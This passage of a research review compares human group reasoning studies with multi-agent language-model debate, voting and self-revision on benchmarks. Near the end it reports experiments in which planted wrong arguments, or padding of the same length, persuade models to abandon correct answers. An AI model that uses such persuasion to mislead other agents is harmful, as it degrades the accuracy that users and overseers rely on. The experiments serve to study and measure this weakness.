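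Talking differs from looking in many ways, so a second experiment isolated the reasons. People who had answered the Linda problem learned how 50 earlier participants had supposedly voted. Some also read one argument for each answer. The table shows how many of those who started with the usual wrong answer switched to the right one:

| What they saw | 45 of 50 chose the right answer | 5 of 50 chose the right answer |
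|---|---|---|
| Vote count only | 0% | 0% |
| Vote count and two arguments | 62% | 47% |

With about 60 people in each row, the difference between 62% and 47% could easily be chance, but the difference between the rows is unlikely to be. A nine-to-one majority persuaded nobody, while an argument persuaded about half of its readers even when it came from the minority.

An authority persuaded more people than a majority did. When the experimenters told participants the right answer, 39% of those who had been wrong accepted it, and 78% did when the experimenters added an argument. But of the 22 people who accepted the answer without an argument, only 7 could fully justify it, compared with 25 of the 40 who had also read the argument. Someone who adopts a right answer without its reasons may be unable to explain it to the next reader.

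The number of arguments each person reads also matters. Claidière and colleagues simulated a population in which 10% of people solve a problem unaided and a correct argument convinces half of the others who see it. Fewer than 20% end up with the right answer if everyone reads one earlier person's argument, compared with about half if everyone reads three. The simulation assumes that wrong arguments never convince anyone, which fits these puzzles but would be risky to assume elsewhere.

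People can also learn the right answer without exchanging reasons. Maciejovsky and Budescu replaced discussion of the Wason task with competitive auctions and found that people learned as much as they did from discussion. They attribute the learning to pooled information and feedback from payoffs. AI agents answering a new question usually get no such feedback, so they have to rely more on what they can check.

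The effect extends to crowds when people exchange arguments. Mercier and Claidière (2021), in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, ran sessions at science fairs in 11 French towns. On the two puzzles, the majority was right in 2 of 13 groups before discussion and in all 13 afterward. On the Linda problem, individual accuracy rose from 12% to 84%. These sessions had no silent comparison groups, so extra time could explain some of the gain, but the earlier experiment suggests it is unlikely to explain most of it.

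### Estimates and forecasts

Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) found in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* that discussion can help people estimate quantities they can't work out by reasoning alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. At a live event, 5,180 people each estimated eight quantities on their own. They then formed groups of five, agreed on answers to four of the questions, with one minute for each, and answered all eight alone again. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first estimates.

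For the four undiscussed questions, averaging the second estimates instead of the first reduced error by less than 3%, so a second try can't explain the gain. The group answers were also more accurate than those from seven formulas for combining the members' first estimates, including the median and an average weighted by confidence. In a follow-up with 100 people, participants rated six descriptions of what they had done, and "We shared arguments and reasoned together" got the highest rating. These ratings are self-reports, and the researchers had no record of the conversations.

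Discussion made estimates within a group more alike, which would worry theorists of voting, but it also made the groups differ more from one another. Averaging final estimates from people in different groups gave 26% less error than averaging the same number of estimates from people in the same group. A designer could apply this to AI agents by running several separate debates and combining their results.

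Discussion can make individual estimates more accurate without improving the group's average. In Mercier and Claidière's sessions, people estimated the number of goals in the 2010 World Cup. Discussion cut the typical person's error from 96 to 52, but the groups' average estimates didn't improve overall, because people with extreme guesses had moved inward from both sides. By contrast, most people had guessed too low on the number of elevators in the Empire State Building, and discussion moved all six group averages toward the correct number.

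Forecasters often use the Delphi method to avoid the social pressures of a meeting. As Rowe and Wright (2001) describe it in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, anonymous experts exchange information over several rounds, and the average of their last estimates is the group's forecast. The organizer may pass on only the panel's numbers or the experts' reasons too, so using Delphi doesn't always mean requiring reasons. In *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting*, work groups used four techniques, including Delphi, to forecast real sales. All four beat an average of the members' initial forecasts, and one of the two largest improvements came in Delphi's first round. In the usual procedure, that round comes before any feedback, so members couldn't have gained from one another's reasons. In *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, Wright and Rowe conclude that changes of opinion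 after deliberation are most likely to be appropriate in a mixed group that protects minority opinions.

*Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence from a direct test of reasoning against exchanging numbers. Participants met in text chatrooms, a setting closer to a debate among AI agents than a face-to-face meeting. Suppose four people guess 100, 200, 500 and 800 meters for the height of the Eiffel Tower. They could drop the extremes and average the rest, which gives 350. Or they could reason that the tower is like a building of 100 stories, each 3.5 meters high, which also gives 350 but doesn't use anybody's first guess.

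The researchers told half of 60 groups to break the problem down like this and the other half to share and combine their estimates. The groups told to break it down made smaller errors, but the effect was modest (0.26 standard deviations). If the errors follow a bell curve, the average group told to break it down did better than about 60% of the other groups.

In another experiment, 80 people broke the problems down in groups of four while 80 others did so alone, typing their working into an empty chatroom. People in both conditions improved more on these questions than on questions they hadn't worked through, so writing out the steps helped, but those in groups improved more. The experiment doesn't show that the extra improvement came from the group members' arguments, because they could also draw on three other people's knowledge.

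### Expecting to explain oneself

Accountability researchers study how people's judgments change when they know they will have to justify them. In a 1983 experiment, Philip Tetlock had participants read the evidence in a criminal case. Those who didn't expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to the evidence they read first. Those who knew beforehand that they would have to justify it avoided this bias, but those who found out only after reading the evidence did not. They had already formed an impression, and the prospect of explaining it didn't undo it.

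In 1989, Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger found that people who knew the views of the person they would answer to moved their own stated opinions toward those views. People who didn't know those views considered more sides of the issue if they hadn't already committed themselves to a position. If they had, they put their effort into defending it.

Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They concluded that people are most likely to think self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it, and don't know what the audience believes. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, is interested in how people reached their judgments, and has a legitimate reason to ask. Otherwise, accountability may have no effect or make a bias worse. For instance, people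 who want to seem thorough may give weight to irrelevant details.

*Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017), by Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, reports on a ten-month forecasting tournament in which some forecasters had to answer for their accuracy and others for their reasoning. The first group's forecasts were more accurate, but the second group shared knowledge more effectively, which made other people's forecasts more accurate. Requiring justifications may therefore help those who read them more than those who write them.

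### From people to AI agents

Discussion suits these puzzles because their solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Problems in mathematics and programming are often like this too, so AI agents might gain most from justifications there. But people who get the Linda problem wrong usually haven't thought of the second possibility, and a classmate can point it out. If every copy of a model overlooks the same possibility, none of them can point it out to the others. *Reasoning and Argumentation*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, lists disagreement among people with common incentives as a condition for useful discussion. Copies of one model can easily have a common goal, but their disagreements may not reflect different knowledge. Even people who know different facts often discuss mainly the facts they share.

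The benefit of separate discussion groups is also doubtful for AI agents. The groups studied by Navajas and colleagues contained different people, whose errors could cancel out. Copies of one model would still share that model's errors, even if they debated in separate groups.

People's indifference to a majority in Claidière and colleagues' experiment may also not carry over to AI agents. Those participants were confident in their first answers and had no reason to please 50 strangers. Language models are trained on text and feedback that may often have favored agreement, so their response to a vote count has to be tested separately. How well people judge arguments between AI debaters is also a separate question, because the debaters may be more persuasive than a fellow student.

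The effect of accountability may be the finding least likely to carry over to AI agents. People who expect questions may prepare for them to avoid embarrassment and protect their reputations. Telling a model that someone will examine its reasons changes its prompt, which may or may not make it reason more carefully. The timing result more plausibly applies to models. A model that writes its answer first has that answer in its context when it writes the justification, much like Tetlock's participants who had already committed themselves. This is another reason to ask for the reasoning first, though a model can settle on an answer before it writes anything.

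## Benchmark comparisons of debate, voting and self-revision

In the first tests of debate among language models, agents that read each other's reasoning got more questions right, which seemed to match the results from human groups. Most of this advantage disappeared when researchers compared debate with stronger alternatives. Nearly all of these tests use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers.

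### The gains of 2023

Du and colleagues tested their three debating copies of GPT-3.5 on 100 questions from each of several benchmarks. These included GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects.

| Method | Arithmetic | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 67.0% | 77.0% | 63.9% |
| One agent that reviews its own answer | 72.1% | 75.0% | 57.7% |
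| Majority vote of three | 69.0% | 81.0% | not tested |
| Debate | 81.8% | 85.0% | 71.1% |

Debate scored highest on all three benchmarks, but on GSM8K it beat voting by only four questions in a hundred, about one standard error. Its lead of almost 13 points in arithmetic is less likely to be due to chance, but the debaters had at least twice as many attempts as the voters. Du and colleagues did not test voting on MMLU because, they wrote, individual responses are not easily comparable. That is true of the biographies they tested alongside it, but an MMLU answer is a single letter, so a vote would have been easy to run.

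Self-review looked poor in these results, so it was natural to credit debate's gains to the other agents. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) proposed that self-review does poorly because once a model is confident in an answer, reviewing its own work no longer gives it new ideas. They therefore had two copies of GPT-3.5 argue, told the second to disagree with the first, and let a judge decide.

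The test had 200 questions with tempting wrong answers. One was how many turns a circle makes when it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. The tempting answer is three, but the correct answer is four, because the trip around the larger circle adds a turn. A single agent got 26.0% of the questions right, self-review 27.5%, a majority vote 29.5% and debate 37.0%. GPT-4, a stronger model, scored 51.0% by itself. The paper gives a randomness setting of zero for its experiments. If that also applied to the vote, the votes would mostly have been identical, making the majority vote a weak baseline for debate.

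### Better prompts for one agent

*Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) compared three debate methods with four alternatives on seven benchmarks, again using GPT-3.5. No method was best on every benchmark. Medprompt, which involves no debate, performed best overall. It shows the model worked examples, has it answer several times, and returns the most common answer. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Medprompt reached 65% with its best settings, Du and colleagues' debate method 64%, and both a single agent and a plain majority vote 60%.

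Those figures overstate how well every method would do in practice, because nobody knows the best settings in advance. Smit and colleagues therefore also chose each method's settings using other benchmarks of the same kind. On medical questions, every method except Liang and colleagues' then beat a single agent. On the non-medical benchmarks, a single agent beat every method except Liang and colleagues' and the majority vote. A designer who tuned a debate on one type of question could easily get worse results by using it on another.

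The final answers from Liang and colleagues' method were also less accurate, on average, than the first debater's opening answers. Smit and colleagues attribute this to the second debater, which has instructions to disagree even when the first is right. Changing the level of agreement requested in the prompt improved the method enough that it could outperform all the non-debate methods in the study. A conclusion about debate can therefore depend on one instruction in the prompt.

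Smit and colleagues also used a 50-question version of the trick questions, with two answer options added to each question. A majority vote scored 56% and Liang and colleagues' method scored 52%. Guessing would score about 50%, so this test is too weak to overturn the original result.

The comparison also depends on how well the single agent is prompted. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, found that one agent with a strong prompt did almost as well as the best discussion method across many reasoning tasks and several models. Discussion did better only when the prompt contained no worked example of a similar problem. A peer's justification may help in much the same way as a worked example, by showing the agent what a good solution looks like. If so, a designer could write one good example instead of running several agents to produce new ones for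 every question.

### A vote with as many answers

Choi and colleagues' martingale theorem predicts no average gain from debate among agents that only count answers. They also tested debate on seven benchmarks, using five copies of either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, two small models from 2024. The study compared a vote on the five opening answers with debates that added two, three or five rounds, in three arrangements.

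The vote averaged 76.9% with Qwen and 72.4% with Llama. The best of the nine debate variants averaged 73.8% with Qwen and 69.9% with Llama, even though the agents had three times as many attempts. With Qwen, the vote's entire lead comes from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the best debate 84%. Without arithmetic, the vote averaged 73.2% and the two-round debate in which every agent reads all the others averaged 73.4%. With Llama, the vote still leads by 2.3 points without arithmetic. Choi and colleagues' summary that voting is on a par with debate in most cases describes these results better than the averages do.

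Accuracy was lower in longer debates. When Qwen agents all read one another's responses, average accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 71.1% after three and 70.5% after five. Accuracy was lowest when a central agent read all the responses and wrote the group's next answer. With Qwen, this arrangement scored 66–67%, compared with 72.1% for a single agent.

In September 2026, Ferreira and colleagues published the broadest test with equal numbers of answers. Averaged over their 23 small models, the results were:

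| Benchmark | One agent | Debate (three agents, three rounds) | Vote among nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 points on GSM8K and 6.6 on MMLU, but a vote among nine answers did equally well. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, the vote scored 2.3 points higher than debate. Debate also took 1.6 times as long and used many more tokens. The comparison covered 23 models from 11 developers, so the result is unlikely to be specific to one model, although every model answered the same 100 questions per benchmark.

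The debaters did correct one another. When the first-round majority was wrong, groups of identical models overturned it 42.9% of the time, and groups of different models did so 63.7% of the time. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten mixed groups, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after that exchange and then stayed flat through the fifth round. But collecting more independent answers, with no exchange between models, also corrected errors.

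Mixing models, the obvious way to reduce shared errors, did not give debate an edge over voting. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 groups of three different models and compared each group's debate with a vote among nine answers from the same three models. The debates averaged 88.4% and the votes 89.4%, a small difference but too consistent to be chance.

Ferreira and colleagues also found a measurement error that could have affected earlier studies. Some debate transcripts exceeded the model's limit on input length without producing any warning. Debate appeared to be 1.8 points worse than voting before they corrected this, and level with it afterward. Grading programs can also mark the wrong answer, because debaters often quote their peers' answers before giving their own and some programs record the first answer they find. Errors like these lower the scores for debate but not for voting.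 They might help explain strange results such as Choi and colleagues' arithmetic scores, where Qwen agents scored 67% after three rounds of discussion while one agent alone scored 81%, but this is speculation.

### Reconsidering alone

Alternatives to debate include voting among more first attempts and letting each agent reconsider alone. *The Cost of Consensus* tests the second with ten copies of each of three small models. In the debate condition, each agent read its nine peers' reasoning before each of two revisions, while in the self-revision condition it saw only its own previous answer. Both conditions ended with a vote. The questions came from GSM-Hard, which has word problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, which consists of difficult MMLU subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

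| Benchmark and model | One answer | Debate | Self-revision | Tokens per question, debate | Tokens per question, self-revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
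| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

In the first row, debate more than doubled the accuracy of a single answer, but the same agents did slightly better when they reconsidered their answers alone, using less than a third of the tokens. Without that second comparison, the result could have been presented as strong evidence for debate. Debate was not the most accurate method in any row. The two Llama differences could be due to chance, and every row except the first is based on 100 questions.

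Debate used more tokens almost entirely because agents had more to read. On GSM-Hard, Qwen agents wrote about the same amount in both conditions (2,428 and 2,336 tokens per question), but they read 15,812 tokens with debate and 3,060 without it. Agreement was also a weaker sign of correctness after debate. On MMLU-Hard, an average of 90% of the Qwen agents gave the same answer after debate, compared with 82% after self-revision, although the debating group was wrong more often.

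In another condition, agents received their peers' reasoning about *unrelated* problems. Qwen's accuracy on GSM-Hard was 63.2% in this condition, higher than in debate with relevant reasoning. The paper acknowledges that a solution to another problem can still demonstrate useful arithmetic, which would fit Wang and colleagues' finding about demonstrations. The result therefore doesn't show that relevant reasons are worthless.

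A bigger problem with applying these results to a justification requirement is that the program cut each peer's reasoning to about 140 tokens, although agents could write 350 tokens on GSM-Hard and 1,024 on MMLU-Hard. An agent reading a peer's reasoning may therefore have missed the step it needed to check. The experiment is good evidence against debate with shortened reasoning among small models, but weaker evidence against debate with complete reasoning.

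### Reading takes room from thinking

Several 2026 studies set a token budget and examine how best to use it. In *Think More or Read More?*, each agent has a fixed window for everything it reads and writes. Suppose the window is 2,000 tokens, the question takes 100 and each peer message takes 300. In a group of three, an agent reads 700 tokens and has 1,300 left for its own reasoning. In a group of six, it reads 1,600 and has 400 left, which may not be enough to finish. Independent voters read no peer messages, so each has 1,900 left for reasoning.

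The paper compares debate with voting across five downloadable models and four reasoning tasks, at 980 combinations of context window and group size. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of them, and debate was significantly better in only 0.5%. The gap nearly disappeared when the context window was large. The paper also cites Wunderlich and colleagues, who found in 2026 that debate did better than voting when each agent had a separate context. The 93% figure therefore applies to agents with limited context, and many of today's models have far larger context windows than these experiments allowed.

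Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue on theoretical grounds for giving all the reasoning tokens to one agent. They rely on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which says that processing a text can't add information about the answer. An agent's message is a processed version of what it has read and worked out, so a single agent that has all the original material and uses it perfectly has at least as much information as a group exchanging messages. In their experiments on questions that require combining several facts, single agents matched or beat groups given the same number of reasoning tokens.

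The argument assumes that a single agent makes good use of long texts, which real models often fail to do. Tran and Kiela expect groups to become competitive in those cases. The theorem also gives a single agent no advantage over a group whose members start with different information, unless the agent first receives all of that information.

*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B on GSM8K and on MuSiQue, whose questions each require several facts. Every method was limited to 960 generated tokens per question.

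| Benchmark and model | One answer | Vote among three | Debate between two |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% |
| MuSiQue, Ministral | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| GSM8K, Llama | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| GSM8K, Ministral | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% |

Debate scored highest in one comparison, voting in two and a single answer in one. Debate's low score with Llama on GSM8K may come from how the token limit was divided, which gave each debater only 192 tokens for its opening solution. Voting's low score with Ministral probably reflects a randomness setting too high for arithmetic.

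In its one win over the vote, debate corrected 47 of Llama's 300 MuSiQue answers and spoiled 37. It corrected 16 and spoiled 2 when the three voters had all disagreed, but corrected 17 and spoiled 18 when they had been unanimous. It therefore makes sense to use debate only on questions where the votes scatter. That rule beat the best single method by 1.3 points with Llama and 1.7 with Ministral, though either gain could be due to chance. It also leaves unanimous wrong answers uncorrected, and users are least likely to notice those errors.

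### Results that favor discussion

Zhao and colleagues report the clearest recent result in favor of debate. On Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, ordinary debate among four agents averaged 74.8%, compared with 71.6% for a vote among 20 answers. On OLMo-3-7B, another small model, the averages were 60.1% and 58.2%. The debating agents had produced only 16 answers by the scored round, so extra attempts don't explain debate's higher averages.

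The average gives equal weight to eight sets of questions, even though the largest has 739 questions and the smallest have 60. With Qwen, a small set of moral questions accounts for 2.5 points of debate's 3.2-point lead, because voting got 30% of them right and debate got 50%. Counting every question equally is fairer. By that count, debate got 1,358 of the 1,685 questions right and voting got 1,325, a lead of 2.0 points. Moral questions account for 12 of those 33 extra correct answers, and most of the rest come from a mathematics competition and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With OLMo, the same count gives 1,192 to 1,184, practically a tie.

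So the Qwen result doesn't come from one subject alone, but it needs repeating. When Zhao and colleagues ran the debate five more times, it averaged 68% on the moral questions instead of 50%, so scores on that set can change a lot between experiments. They didn't rerun the vote, and its score might have changed too.

Zhao and colleagues' other results suggest where debate helps. On GPQA, the four Qwen agents' opening vote was right on 47.1% of questions, but at least one agent was right on 67.6%, so choosing the correct answer whenever an agent had it would have added about 20 points. Debate raised accuracy to 51.7%. It added nothing on a set of mathematics problems where the opening vote was already right 91.3% of the time. These comparisons use a vote among only four answers, so some of the GPQA gain may come from the extra attempts agents make during debate. Zhao and colleagues say their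 results don't imply that debate is generally better than voting.

Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared rules for how a group of agents reaches a decision. Three copies of Llama 3 8B, a model from 2024, played different experts and discussed each question. Under consensus rules, they stopped when enough of them agreed on a solution. Under voting rules, they discussed the question for three rounds and then voted.

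Consensus did better on knowledge questions, scoring 54.0% to voting's 51.7% on MMLU and 36.0% to 31.1% on a harder version of it. Voting did better on reasoning tasks, by 26 points on a set of murder mysteries, 13 on reading comprehension and 0.2 on questions that require several steps of everyday reasoning. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that consensus makes agents check a factual claim repeatedly, while voting preserves several lines of reasoning. That is plausible, but the two methods nearly tied on the everyday reasoning questions, so "reasoning" may be too broad a category for choosing between them.

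Every group in this study talked before it decided, so the results are not evidence against an independent vote, and they give some support to independence. Having every agent draft a solution before reading anyone else's improved performance by up to 3.3%, and a method that also restricted communication improved it by up to 7.4%. More rounds of discussion before the vote slightly lowered accuracy. Consensus also took fewer rounds than voting, an average of 1.4 against 3.4.

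### Old models and bundled changes

Equal-budget tests of debate on the frontier models of 2026 are very hard to find. Most of the results above come from GPT-3.5 or from small downloadable models. Qian's committees included models from the GPT-5.6 family, but they discussed opinion questions, which can't be used to measure accuracy. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because a frontier model gets nearly everything right on these benchmarks, leaving no room for debate to improve its answers. That is a good reason to use small models, but the results may not apply to large models on harder questions.

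Better models could make debate more or less useful. They may judge a peer's argument more accurately, or they may already check their own work so well that a peer adds little. Zhao and colleagues found that discussion did not improve on the opening vote with Qwen2.5-3B but did with the newer Qwen3-4B, which hints that better models gain more from debate. But when Choi and colleagues moved from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to one with 32 billion, they found that voting still accounted for most of the gain.

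Even with the newest models, comparing debate with voting would not isolate the effect of reading other agents' reasons. An agent in a debate also gets another attempt, sees its peers' answers and has to handle a longer prompt. If reading reasons added three points of accuracy and following the majority's answers removed three, debate would tie with voting, just as it would if neither had any effect. A self-revision control accounts for the extra attempt, but not for the peers' answers or the longer prompt. Ties between debate and voting also do not show that writing justifications is useless, since the voters usually wrote out their reasoning too.

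Voting also needs answers that a program can match. Du and colleagues couldn't hold a vote on their biographies because each agent produced a different list of facts. Debate raised accuracy on that task from 66.0% to 73.8%. Many agent tasks, such as writing a plan or reviewing a contract, resemble the biographies more than GSM8K. Groups need some other way to combine their members' work on those tasks, and a tie between debate and voting on multiple-choice questions is little help in choosing one.

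## Experiments that show peers' answers with and without their reasons

To measure how reading reasons affects a debate, researchers have to remove the reasons from the messages and keep everything else the same. Two studies from 2026 do this, one with GPT-4o and one with three small downloadable models. In both, reasons strongly influenced individual agents, but debate did little to improve the groups' accuracy.

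### Three versions of the second round

Hao and colleagues took their main set of questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options. Five copies of GPT-4o disagreed on 1,048 of the 4,900 questions in the first round and answered those again under three conditions: self-revision, answer-only messages from the other four copies, and full reasoning, which added the reasons for those answers. The conditions ran separately from the same starting point, so each agent can be compared with itself across conditions. Eight questions have no second-round data, which leaves 1,040 questions and 5,200 individual answers per condition.

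All three prompts told the agent to reconsider and write out its reasoning, so the experiment tests the effect of reading justifications, not of writing them.

| Condition | Answers changed (disputed questions) | Individual accuracy (disputed questions) | Accuracy of the group vote (all questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | – | 36.9% | 76.22% |
| Self-revision | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.35% |
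| Answer-only | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.18% |
| Full reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.35% |

GPT-4o changed 37% of its answers without hearing from any other agent. These were questions on which its copies had already disagreed, so its answers were unstable to begin with. Some of that instability is variation from one call to the next. When Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o each of 198 graduate-level science questions three times in identical words, its answers differed on 62. Asking an agent to "reconsider" also leads to more changes than a neutral request would, and an agent that can't see how it reached its first answer probably has to solve the question again instead of checking its earlier work.

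These solitary changes did some good. They corrected 727 answers and spoiled 452, while 744 went from one wrong answer to another.

Individual accuracy rose nine points from the agents' first answers to the answers they gave after seeing their peers' answers and full reasoning. Reconsidering alone accounted for 5.3 of those points, seeing peers' answers for another 2.3, and reading their reasons for the last 1.4.

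However, the reasons did not improve the accuracy of the group's answer, which is what a user sees. Compared with self-revision, full reasoning corrected the group's answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107. The exact tie is partly luck. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.59 percentage points either way across all 4,900 questions, or about 2.8 points either way on the disputed ones, the only questions where the vote could change. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit on disputed questions but not a small one. Full reasoning also used 57% more tokens than self-revision.

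GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models behave differently. Copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash disagreed on only 141 of the same 4,900 questions and copies of Qwen3-Plus on 337, so they have far less to settle by debate. Qwen3-Plus also changed fewer answers when it saw its peers' answers (48%) than when it reconsidered alone (74%).

### Corrections and new errors

Hao and colleagues excluded every case in which an agent changed its answer when reconsidering alone, to find the changes that peers caused. In 960 of the remaining 3,277 cases, the agent switched to a peer's answer when it saw peers' answers without their reasons. Of these switches, 349 were from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another.

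In another 487 cases, the agent kept its own answer when it saw only its peers' answers but switched to a peer's answer when it could also read the reasons. Of these switches, 146 corrected an error, 166 introduced one, and 175 replaced one wrong answer with another. If reasons mainly helped agents recognize the truth, most of these switches should have been corrections.

Those 487 cases leave out agents that would have switched after seeing bare answers but did not switch when they also saw reasons, which makes reasons look slightly harmful. With these agents included, the stable agents made 445 corrections when they saw full reasoning and 349 when they saw only answers. They made 380 new errors with full reasoning and 295 with only answers, so the reasons added 96 corrections and 85 errors.

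The next table breaks these figures down by how many of the four peers gave the same answer as the agent. The correction columns include only agents with at least one correct peer, because the others had no correct answer to adopt.

| Peers sharing the agent's answer | Gave up a right answer: answer-only | Gave up a right answer: full reasoning | Corrected a wrong answer: answer-only | Corrected a wrong answer: full reasoning |
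|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4% | 95.9% | 60.1% | 75.8% |
| 1 | 41.6% | 61.3% | 47.9% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 24.9% | 34.0% | 43.5% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 6.5% | 18.9% | 14.8% |

Reasons affected agents most when few or no peers agreed with them. An agent alone with the right answer gave it up in 94 of 98 cases after reading four peers' reasoning, compared with 67 of 98 after seeing only their answers. In the bottom row, four agents share a wrong answer and the fifth has the right one. A group most needs reasons in this situation, because a majority vote is certain to pick the wrong answer. Yet the four were no more likely to accept the lone agent's answer when they could read its reasoning. They accepted it in 14.8% of cases, compared with 18.9% when they saw only the answer.

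People solving the logic puzzles described earlier were much more selective than GPT-4o. The comparison slightly disadvantages GPT-4o, because it read four arguments while people read one or two, and because many MMLU-Pro questions depend on specialist knowledge, for which there may be no short proof. Still, GPT-4o showed little of the selectivity that made argument useful to people. Reading the reasons made agents more likely to switch but no better at choosing when to switch. After adjusting for how much support each agent had, Hao and colleagues found that corrections were 8.8 points more likely than new errors with answer-only messages and 8.3 points more likely with full reasoning.

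Individual accuracy rose by 1.4 points, or 72 answers, when the reasons were added, and the stable agents' extra corrections explain only a small part of that. The rise may also have come from fewer agents switching to an option that no peer had chosen, which happened 295 times with answer-only messages and 38 times with full reasoning. Most of those answers were probably wrong, since each question has only one right option.

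### How many peers have the right answer

Peers can't correct an agent if none of them has the right answer. Of the 1,811 agents that were wrong and kept their answer when reconsidering alone, 49% had no correct peer, and only 11% had a majority of correct peers.

Hao and colleagues sent peers' answers, without reasons, to 250 agents whose initial answers were wrong. They constructed the peers' answers using the answer key.

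| Correct peers out of four | Agents that ended with the right answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

Having one correct peer against three that agreed on a wrong answer raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 8.4 points. A second correct peer, which made the two sides equal in number, raised it by another 47 points. GPT-4o mostly went by how many peers gave each answer, whereas a nine-to-one majority did not sway the participants in the puzzle experiment at all.

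Zhao and colleagues ran a related test on questions for which their agents had proposed both right and wrong answers. Average accuracy was 32.5% when an agent received neutral text and 65.5% when it received three short messages supporting the right answer. This shows that agents can accept correction, but in both tests the researchers decided who would be right. In a real group, some agents would have to find the right answer themselves before they could correct the others.

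### Four ways to support a wrong answer

In another experiment, Hao and colleagues kept a peer's wrong answer the same and varied only the support for it. The peer gave the answer alone, with an assertion that it was correct, with generic text that didn't address the question, or with a plausible argument written by GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model. In one case, GPT-5.4 argued that an immune disorder had caused a patient's blocked sinuses, because a simple infection would be unlikely to affect her sinuses, ear and throat together. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

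| Support for the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Assertion that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Plausible argument about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

A plausible argument raised adoption the most with all three models. With GPT-4o, it raised adoption by 22.6 points over the bare answer. Generic text had a less consistent effect, raising adoption by 13 points over an assertion with GPT-4o, lowering it by 12 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and making almost no difference with Qwen3-Plus. In a second run with different materials, generic text raised GPT-4o's adoption by only two points over the bare answer, while a specific argument raised it by another 12.

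The rates themselves don't describe ordinary debates, because Hao and colleagues drew the 500 cases from 100 questions on which GPT-4o had seemed prone to abandon a right answer after reading its peers' reasons. The lower rates for the other two models don't prove they are harder to mislead, since the questions weren't chosen for those models' weaknesses. Hao and colleagues also told the model in every prompt that its earlier answer had been the right one, which was true of GPT-4o in only 253 cases. In 193 of the others, GPT-4o had originally chosen the option the peer recommended, so some of its "adoption" was a return to its first choice. That raises all the GPT-4o figures but should affect the differences between them less.

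The generic text was about 130 tokens longer than the assertion, and the plausible argument was about 100 tokens longer than the generic text, so some of the argument's effect could come from its length.

*Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) controlled for length directly. The experimenters used Hunyuan-7B, a small 2025 model from Tencent, to try to persuade Qwen2.5-7B to abandon correct answers to MMLU questions. Hunyuan writes out long reasoning before its reply, and the experimenters either showed this reasoning with the reply or replaced it with something else.

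| Text shown with Hunyuan's reply | Share of right answers abandoned for the wrong one |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| Hunyuan's own working | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| Its conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's working on the same question | 32.4% |

Padding was nearly as persuasive as real working, and repeating the conclusion was more persuasive than either. Content did matter in the last row, where adding another model's working made Hunyuan's reply less persuasive than the reply alone, possibly because the working contradicted it.

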